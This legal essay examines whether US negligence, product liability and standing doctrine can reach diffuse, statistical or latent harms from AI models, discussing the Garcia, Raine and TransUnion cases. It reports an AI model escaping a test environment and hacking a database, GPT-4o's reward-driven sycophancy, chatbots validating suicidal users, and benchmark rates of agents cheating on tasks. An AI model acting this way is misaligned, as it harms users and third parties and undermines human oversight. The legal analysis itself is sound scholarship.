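# Whether the law can reach diffuse harms from an AI model when there is no identifiable incident

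## What a harm without an incident is, and what courts normally require

Liability law determines when a person or company is legally responsible for harm to someone else. In the United States, most rules about injury belong to tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Courts usually begin with an incident, meaning a particular event at a known time that harmed a known person or property. For example, a van hits a cyclist or a pharmacist hands over the wrong pills, and the rest of the case concerns that event.

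Artificial intelligence also causes incidents of this ordinary kind. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's database. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites the episode in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) among the dangers that may already be materialising. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), the intrusion lasted four and a half days and left a record of roughly 17,600 recovered actions. Lawyers may argue about fault in such a case, but they have a victim, a date and a log. An AI model can also do damage, or create a danger of it, without leaving any of these.

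### One set of weights, many users

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with a very large number of internal values, called weights. Training sets those values, and the company then copies the file of weights to as many servers as it needs. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, wrote that every server loads the same file and that the file never changes once loaded (quoted in Willison 2024). Answers still differ because each conversation has its own context and businesses that build on a model add their own instructions, but the model's underlying tendencies are the same for everyone.

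Such a tendency is a disposition, a model's general inclination to behave in a certain way, such as flattering its users, across many conversations or tasks. Developers try to shape dispositions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants for its model, describes an effort to train "broadly beneficial dispositions". It also warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

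A financial adviser who flatters clients harms those clients, while a model that flatters harms some share of its own users and of the users of every product built on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to all the applications that depend on it. Yet any single answer may look harmless, and one overly kind comment on a weak business plan is hardly a wrong. A court might therefore be unable to identify which output did the damage, even if the model's tendency to flatter had done users a great deal of harm in total.

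### Scattered harm, statistical harm and latent risk

Scattered harm consists of real injuries that are each too small or too isolated to be worth a lawsuit. Suppose a shopping assistant tends to agree with whatever its user already wants, and so leads ten million people to overpay by three dollars each. Together they lose thirty million dollars, but nobody hires a lawyer over three dollars, and most of them will never notice the loss.

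Statistical harm means extra injuries that are visible across a population but that nobody can trace to the model in any individual case. For example, among a million users with a history of mental illness, 1,000 might normally have a breakdown in a given year. A chatbot that tends to confirm delusions might raise that number to 1,100. Doctors could not tell which of those 1,100 people would have avoided a breakdown without the chatbot.

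OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* calculates that this comes to 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The number does not measure harm done by the model, since many of these people would have been ill anyway and some may turn to a chatbot because they are ill. Finding the extra cases would require comparing users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT. The paper also notes that no system yet tracks AI harms, and it treats every reported figure as a minimum. That is reasonable for reports of injury, but 630,000 could just as well be far above the number of people ChatGPT has made worse.

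Latent risk is the chance of future injury from a disposition or capability that has injured nobody so far. Biological weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. Ramakrishnan observes that no successful attack of this sort appears in the public record. The ability is therefore a latent capability, something harmful that a model can do but is not yet known to have done in the world. Latent capabilities can still lead to incidents, as one model's hacking skill did within days in the July 2026 break-in.

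### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the most general tort. To win, the plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove all four of its elements: that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001) found in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* that every state, with perhaps two exceptions, follows this four-part account.

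Duty is often the first obstacle to a claim over scattered harm. Negligence law generally requires companies to take care not to injure people physically, but it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer. Under existing doctrine, the developer owed the customer no duty, so she has no negligence claim. The overcharged shoppers would fail for the same reason. If the small injury were physical, such as a rash from bad skincare advice, all four elements of negligence might be present, but the claim would still be worth less than the filing fee.

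The usual answer to small claims is the class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 US federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute and found 37 that involved class actions. Of these, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes and only nine on tort claims. Pooling small losses seems to work mainly where a legislature has written a statute that covers them.

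Statistical harm is hard to take to court because of the need to prove causation. A civil plaintiff must ordinarily show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. In the example above, the chatbot harmed 100 of the 1,100 people who broke down, so the chance that it harmed any given one of them is about 9%. On those numbers alone, all 1,100 would lose, including the 100 it did harm. Courts in toxic-exposure cases, however, have developed ways of using population figures as proof.

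Besides showing that the model caused the injury, the plaintiff must connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer carelessly skipped a round of safety tests, for example, she must show that the tests would have led the company to hold the model back or fix it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, many judges let a jury presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, saying that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the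 negligence caused it.

The reply works well for a single plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness, but less well for a purely statistical harm. A rule that compensated all 1,100 people would make the developer pay for 1,000 breakdowns that would have happened without the model.

A latent risk has not yet injured anyone. Breach may still be easy to show, since a company can be negligent merely by selling something too dangerous. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But that suit concerned a woman who had died, and the same conduct would not have supported a negligence claim if the drug had injured no one.

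### The case for negligence anyway

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms. One reason they give is that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, especially as developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Another is that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, the businesses that deploy the applications, and users. They add that private companies have less reason to spend money on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their survey makes no policy recommendations and leaves open how courts will handle these difficulties. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more pessimistic and argues that modern AI systems undermine assumptions on which liability law rests, including traceable causes and identifiable human agency.

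Ramakrishnan accepts part of this but still defends negligence as the main tort for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products run. On opacity, he argues that judges have never needed to see inside the machine. In car cases, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the fatality rate of the product line. They also judge human error without understanding neurons. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a court to judge a model's disposition, because a rate of bad behaviour across many conversations is the same type of evidence as a fatality rate.

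His larger argument compares negligence with its rivals. Product liability, which makes sellers answer for defective products, may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, or one that thieves steal. Strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm however careful it was, could discourage developers from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to other people. It also works badly when the possible harm is larger than the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and who can choose among three safety programmes. Multiplying out his figures gives these expected costs:

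| Safety programme | Price | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic programme is the cheapest for it and the worst for everyone else. Under negligence, if a jury would regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but it still costs the developer more than skimping and risking bankruptcy. On these numbers, negligence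 does better than strict liability but falls well short of what is needed, which fits Ramakrishnan's view that the problem remains severe under either rule.

He proposes two reforms that courts could make on their own. The first would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, such as fraud. The second would treat a flagrant malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, as enough evidence of carelessness for a case to reach a jury. These reforms would help people who can point to what the model did to them, but they would do little about mild flattery spread over millions of conversations, because it doesn't resemble serious wrongdoing or involve a flagrant malfunction.

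Liability also gives developers a reason not to study whether their models harm people. Such research creates evidence for future plaintiffs, including evidence that the company knew of the harm, which can expose it to punitive damages. This problem is worse for statistical harm, because people can detect such harm only by counting cases, and the developer usually holds the data.

### Other remedies, other enforcers

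A plaintiff must prove the four elements to get damages in negligence, which are money to compensate for an injury. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Since an injunction can prevent harm as well as end it, the person asking for one may be able to rely on a threatened injury. A civil penalty is money paid to the government for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach hurt anyone. Damages are almost by definition unavailable for a latent risk, but an injunction or a civil penalty may still be possible.

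Who brings the case matters because private plaintiffs normally sue over their own injuries, while public enforcers can act for the public under statutes that define the wrong by the defendant's conduct. These enforcers include state attorneys general and the federal consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In one case that Yu and Hutson describe, the FTC pursued a business called Click Profit over false or unsubstantiated claims that it used AI to pick profitable products for online sales. However, governments appear as plaintiffs only 21 times in the sample. Yu and Hutson also looked for disputes about certifying AI as safe and found none.

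That sample covers only federal courts, and much AI litigation takes place elsewhere. Tort law is mostly state law, but federal courts also apply it when, for example, the two sides come from different states. A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and some are less strict, so whether a court will hear a case about risk can depend on where it is filed.

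All of this still requires a court to look back at what a defendant did. An ex ante rule is a duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a model or report its dangers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends regulation alongside tort law because tort law acts after the event and cannot prevent every harm. Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to investigate or disclose harms, but those penalties would depend on an injured person first winning a suit, and he doubts that any adjustment to liability would be enough. He wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate risks, and independent parties to have the power to check that they do.

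Tran makes the opposite complaint, that work on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and too few scholars have asked who should compensate the victims. She argues that risk assessments cannot reliably foresee harms that emerge only once people use a system. The two positions are compatible. A duty to test whether a model will help with biological weapons can bind a developer before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody has thought of the danger. A disposition that nobody thought to test for will come to light, if at all, through the people it has already affected.

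## Chatbot injury suits: a model's general behaviour as a design defect

A person seriously injured by a model's disposition can bring a product liability claim, usually by alleging a design defect. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it, while a manufacturing defect affects a single item, such as a cracked bottle. A disposition resembles a design defect because the same weights generate the responses to every user. A plaintiff suing over her own injury can therefore ask a court to judge how the model behaves in general.

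### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

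OpenAI traced the problem to the model's training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

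A plaintiff would have strong evidence that the update was defective, because OpenAI had described the flaw and the training choice behind it, and already had a less sycophantic version. But the update was live for only about four days, and the plaintiff would have to show that conversations in those days had injured her. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known suit against OpenAI, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows that it was worse than the previous version, but doesn't show that the previous version was safe.

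### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed court opinion on chatbots as defective products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. He became absorbed in conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after messaging one of them. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

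Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have put it outside strict product liability. They could also cite many cases in which courts refused to treat ideas and words as products, including suits that blamed video games for killings. Conway found a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft's app more helpful. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims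 arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

Her examples of design choices were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia had also complained about what the characters said, including sexual remarks and comments about suicide. Conway let the claims proceed because Garcia alleged that those harmful conversations could not have happened without the design defects.

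Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of this line because the company's training produces it, but it consists entirely of what the chatbot says. A missing age check, by contrast, is a defect regardless of what the chatbot says. The closest comparison in the ruling is the chatbot's mannerisms, including stuttering and noises such as "Uhm", which Conway counted as design. This suggests that a manner of speaking that runs through every conversation can be a feature of the product. A developer would answer that, unlike a stutter, agreeing with a user's despair expresses an idea.

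The ruling also helps plaintiffs who sue for negligence. Florida law does not normally require anyone to prevent the suicide of a person outside their custody. Conway still found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle it along with several similar suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings and no published terms. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law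 professor Eric Goldman raised the possibility that early wins like Garcia's give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome of such suits.

### Raine and the coordinated suits in California

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence after their son Adam died by suicide. Their lawyers called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's confidant and that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations or send them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted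 material.

Other families also sued. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it alleged a common set of design defects, including heightened sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, and mannerisms meant to convey human empathy. They argued that their cases involved the same version of the same product. That version was GPT-4o, according to the *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them.

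In a coordinated proceeding, unlike a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate suit and must prove a separate injury. One judge handles the questions the suits share, so a single ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective could affect all of them. The injured person need not have been a user. One of the twelve plaintiffs is a bank acting as executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions.

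Murphy's order paused the suits until a coordination judge took over. By 1 December 2026, 33 of them were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, has let a related suit over the Adams killing go ahead separately, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

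The argument that everyone used the same version also weakens as the group grows. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the Lebanese family's suit, died in April 2026. His conversations with ChatGPT took place about a year after the sycophancy update. If ChatGPT was running a different model by then, evidence about GPT-4o's training might not help his father much.

If OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service succeeded, the families would have to prove negligence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the exemption of services from strict liability to judges' reluctance to impose it on professionals such as doctors and architects, who sell their judgment. She quotes a California court that defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". That definition favours the families because no human writes ChatGPT's answers, but the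 same court defined a product as a physical article, which weakens their case. Sharkey would drop both definitions and let a claim proceed when it concerns something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

### Two tests for a defective design

US courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, and states differ in how they combine them. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. A stricter form requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product's useful features. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test but that few have adopted the strict form.

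Florida's highest court rejected the strict form in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept consumer expectations as its test, so Garcia might have won without proposing an alternative chatbot design. California, where the OpenAI cases are pending, allows plaintiffs to use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff using the risk-utility test has to show only that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

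The consumer expectations test suits the worst allegations. Few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss their child's suicide plans approvingly, and a jury needs no expert to see that. But the California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors may have no settled expectation about how firmly a chatbot should contradict a deluded adult over several weeks of conversation. Milder flattery would probably pass the test, since people are used to it and many enjoy it.

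The risk-utility test can deal with that kind of gradual effect. The jury would weigh the extra danger of an agreeable chatbot against whatever users gain from its warmth, and in California OpenAI would have to show that the benefits outweigh the danger. Placing that burden on OpenAI helps plaintiffs because the company has the training records and usage data. OpenAI would also have difficulty claiming that it could not make the model less sycophantic, since it did so within days in April 2025.

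Plaintiffs may also be able to use safety measures added after an injury as evidence. Many courts do not allow this to prove fault, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. The Raines could therefore try to show the jury the parental controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025.

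### Comparative tests as evidence of a safer design

A plaintiff could also point to a competitor's model. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

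A developer whose agent cheats in half of its runs cannot easily use the common defence that all models behave this way, since at least one competitor has almost eliminated the behaviour in the same scenarios. The tracker expresses a model's general tendency as a rate, much like the fatality rates that Ramakrishnan mentions in car cases.

Proving a reasonable alternative design would take more evidence. The models differ in price, speed and ability, so a low cheating rate might come with disadvantages that some customers would not accept. Comparing models from one company helps a little. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google sells its Flash models as the faster and cheaper line. The best evidence would be two versions of one model that differed only in the disputed training choice, and usually only the developer has those.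 A plaintiff might get them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

A rate measured in December 2026 also shows little about what OpenAI could have built when it first released GPT-4o in May 2024. And cheating on a task is a different disposition from flattering a distressed user, so there is no reason to assume that a model with little of one has little of the other. The families would need a similar comparison for sycophancy or for responses to suicidal users, using models from the same period as GPT-4o.

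None of these rates measures injury. A test run that ends in cheating usually hurts nobody, and scenarios designed to tempt a model may be much rarer in ordinary use. The number of people exposed also matters, because a model with a far better score can still misbehave more often if it is used more. A model that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times, while one that cheats in 62.8% of 10,000 tasks cheats 6,280 times.

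In an individual case, rates could still help prove part of causation. Suppose 62.8% and 0.8% were the rates at which two chatbots endorsed a suicidal user's reasoning in similar conversations. If the transcript showed that the first chatbot had done so with the plaintiff's son, the figures would be evidence that the second would almost certainly have answered differently. An expert could test this more directly by replaying the son's messages to the second chatbot many times. But the son would probably have written something else after the first changed answer, and no replay can show whether he would have lived.

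### User conduct and the causes of suicide

OpenAI's main factual defence is that other things caused these deaths. Its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI said he had broken terms of use that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI makes a related argument when a user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned.

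Misuse is a weak defence when the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Many teenagers use ChatGPT, and some will be in distress. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about its turbines even though they became dangerous only after someone else added asbestos parts. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This makes it harder to blame users for talking to ChatGPT at length. In California, a user's carelessness generally reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim.

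Causation is the more serious problem. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and the death. That rule has exceptions, and in California a plaintiff need only prove that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. Families also have the chat transcript, a complete record of exposure that victims of pollution rarely get. But a jury may read it as evidence either that the chatbot encouraged the suicide or that it discouraged it.

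### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive what its chatbots said. It relied on decades of decisions dismissing suits over films, games and music that had allegedly led to suicide or murder. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She asked whether words assembled by a language model express anything, and relied on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to AI.

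*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the ruling was wrong. The criticism has some force. Barrett was discussing how platforms remove posts, and she raised the point as a question. A person who asks a chatbot about politics receives ideas in words, and it would be strange if the government could freely censor the answers because no human wrote them. A court could accept that chatbot output is speech and still hold a company liable for failing to check ages or to interrupt a conversation about self-harm, since neither claim requires the court to penalise an opinion.

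Plaintiffs want to show that a company deliberately designed its model's disposition, because this makes the disposition look like part of the product. But the same evidence could help the company argue that people made an expressive choice about how the model should speak, which Conway had found missing. The company has a much weaker free speech argument when the disposition is accidental, as with the sycophancy of April 2025.

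Section 230, a federal law of 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. Character Technologies did not rest its motion on this law, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses it among the defences in the coordinated suits. The families have a good reply, because ChatGPT writes its own answers and the law does not protect a company from claims over information it helped to create, even in part. A sentence composed by OpenAI's model is very different from a stranger's post, although OpenAI could respond that the model draws on text written by other people and on the user's own prompts.

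Plaintiffs can also rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of boys killed in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the claim concerned Snap's own design and did not treat the company as the publisher of anyone's message.

### What an individual suit can change

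A successful suit could affect people who never went to court. Garcia asked for an order that would have changed how Character.AI's chatbots worked, as AEI noted. Even damages can lead a company to retrain a model if it expects hundreds more claims. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 also cite sycophancy, but their main claim is that the company misled the public about safety.

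A private plaintiff cannot bring a product liability claim over a model's disposition alone. Sharkey describes the injury in these cases as typically physical harm or property damage, and courts usually reject claims when a defect has caused only financial loss or has not yet hurt anyone. Someone persuaded by GPT-4o's responses to make a foolish purchase during those four days in April 2025 would have no ordinary product liability claim, however clearly OpenAI had admitted the flaw.

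## TransUnion v. Ramirez: when a risk of harm is enough to sue

A legislature could try to help that buyer by passing a statute that, for example, entitled every user of a carelessly tested model to $500 without proof of injury. Congress has passed a similar law for credit records. But in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that more than three-quarters of the class members who had won money under that law had no right to sue in federal court.

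### The false terrorist alerts

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, which sell reports on people's finances to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began selling an add-on that checked each person's name against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. Sandra Cortez sued over this in 2005 and won. The jury added a note to its verdict urging TransUnion to revamp its practices, and an appeals court called the failure to compare birth dates reprehensible, but TransUnion still did not compare them.

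In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez he was on a "terrorist list" and could not buy the car. His wife bought it instead. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file. The company sent a copy that left out the terrorist-list alert, then a letter that mentioned the alert but left out the summary of his legal rights. He cancelled a trip to Mexico and later sued.

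The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. If an agency wilfully breaks the rules, the consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, as well as punitive damages. Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter during seven months of 2011, a class of 8,185 people. Both sides agreed that in those months TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them and none on the other 6,332. The jury awarded each class member about $7,300, or more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

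### Concrete harm and its historical models

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads this as requiring the plaintiff to have a concrete injury, meaning one that actually exists. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that a violation of a statute does not meet this requirement by itself. He gave the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of a federal law. The neighbour can sue, but a woman in Hawaii whom the pollution has not harmed cannot, even if Congress has passed a law that lets both claim damages.

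Physical injury and lost money always count as concrete. For less tangible harms, a judge looks for a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information. The 1,853 class members passed this test because telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist is much like defamation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were literally true because they mentioned only a "potential match", but the majority did not require the harm to be identical to a traditional one.

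The claims of the other 6,332 class members failed because defamation requires someone to publish the statement. Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The whole class had also complained about the two confusing mailings, but only Ramirez had standing on those claims. He had offered no evidence that any other member had opened the envelopes.

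Some harms from AI models have obvious historical counterparts. A chatbot that tells an employer that a job applicant is a thief has done something close to defamation, and one that reveals a user's medical history has disclosed private information. It is much harder to find an old lawsuit that resembles months of mild flattery or a gentle push towards the model's political views. Congress could call these injuries, and judges would give its view some weight, but Kavanaugh wrote that Congress cannot turn something harmless into an injury. In a footnote he considered a law that would let every American collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution rule. People the pollution had not harmed could not sue under it in federal court, and a similar law about unsafe AI would presumably have the same limit.

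### Risk as a ground for damages and for injunctions

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent their alerts to a lender at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can seek an injunction to prevent the harm, but needs more than the risk to seek damages. He gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely.

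This makes sense for car crashes, where the woman loses little by waiting because she will know whether the driver hit her and who he was. A person whose breakdown a chatbot may have caused might never know whether it did. In a catastrophe, the victims might find that the developer could not pay. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company worth $5 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, which would leave most victims with nothing.

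Kavanaugh added that the risk was too speculative, because the 6,332 had not proved that a lender was likely to ask for their reports. They also had not shown that they knew of the alerts. In a footnote, he declined to decide whether distress at knowing about a risk could itself be a concrete injury.

The plaintiffs also argued that, because their claims covered 46 months and the agreed figures covered only seven, TransUnion had probably sent out many of the remaining reports in the other 39. If 23% of the class had a report sent out in each seven-month period, about 80% would have had one sent out within 46 months. The true share was probably lower, since everyone in the class had asked for their file during those seven months, and people tend to do that when they are about to borrow. Kavanaugh called the argument serious but rejected it because it did not prove that TransUnion had sent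 out any particular number of the 6,332 reports. He wrote that the lawyers could have contacted the class members and asked. Plaintiffs with evidence of a purely statistical harm from a chatbot would meet the same objection, and asking users would not help because they do not know whether the chatbot harmed them.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas, usually one of the court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent, and the three liberal justices joined it. He argued that early American courts distinguished between rights that belong to an individual and duties owed to the whole community, and that people suing over their individual rights did not have to prove damage. The first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums from infringers without showing that they had lost money. The credit reporting law created duties to each consumer, so Thomas would have let all 8,185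 class members keep their verdict. He also noted that TransUnion had sent false alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be high enough to show a real risk of harm if that was not.

Justice Elena Kagan also dissented. She could not see why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Unlike Thomas, she would require a real harm or a real risk of harm, but she would usually defer to Congress on whether one existed.

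Thomas's argument about risk is stronger, since a one-in-four chance within seven months is not remote. Under his theory, users could also sue for the imagined $500 payment if the statute made careful testing a duty owed to each of them. But a duty to check whether a model can help build biological weapons seems to be owed to the community, and Thomas agrees that a private plaintiff must show actual harm to sue over a breach of that kind of duty.

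### How likely the harm must be

A risk can support an injunction if it is large enough. The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which requires an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. There, environmental groups challenged a rule that limited where the federal government had to protect endangered species. Their members hoped to see the animals again one day but had no definite plans to travel, so the threatened injury was not imminent.

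In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would use it to intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The majority required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", but found that this one depended on a long chain of possibilities. The government would have to target the contacts, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting their communications and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. The groups had also spent money to keep their communications private, but the majority said they could not manufacture standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

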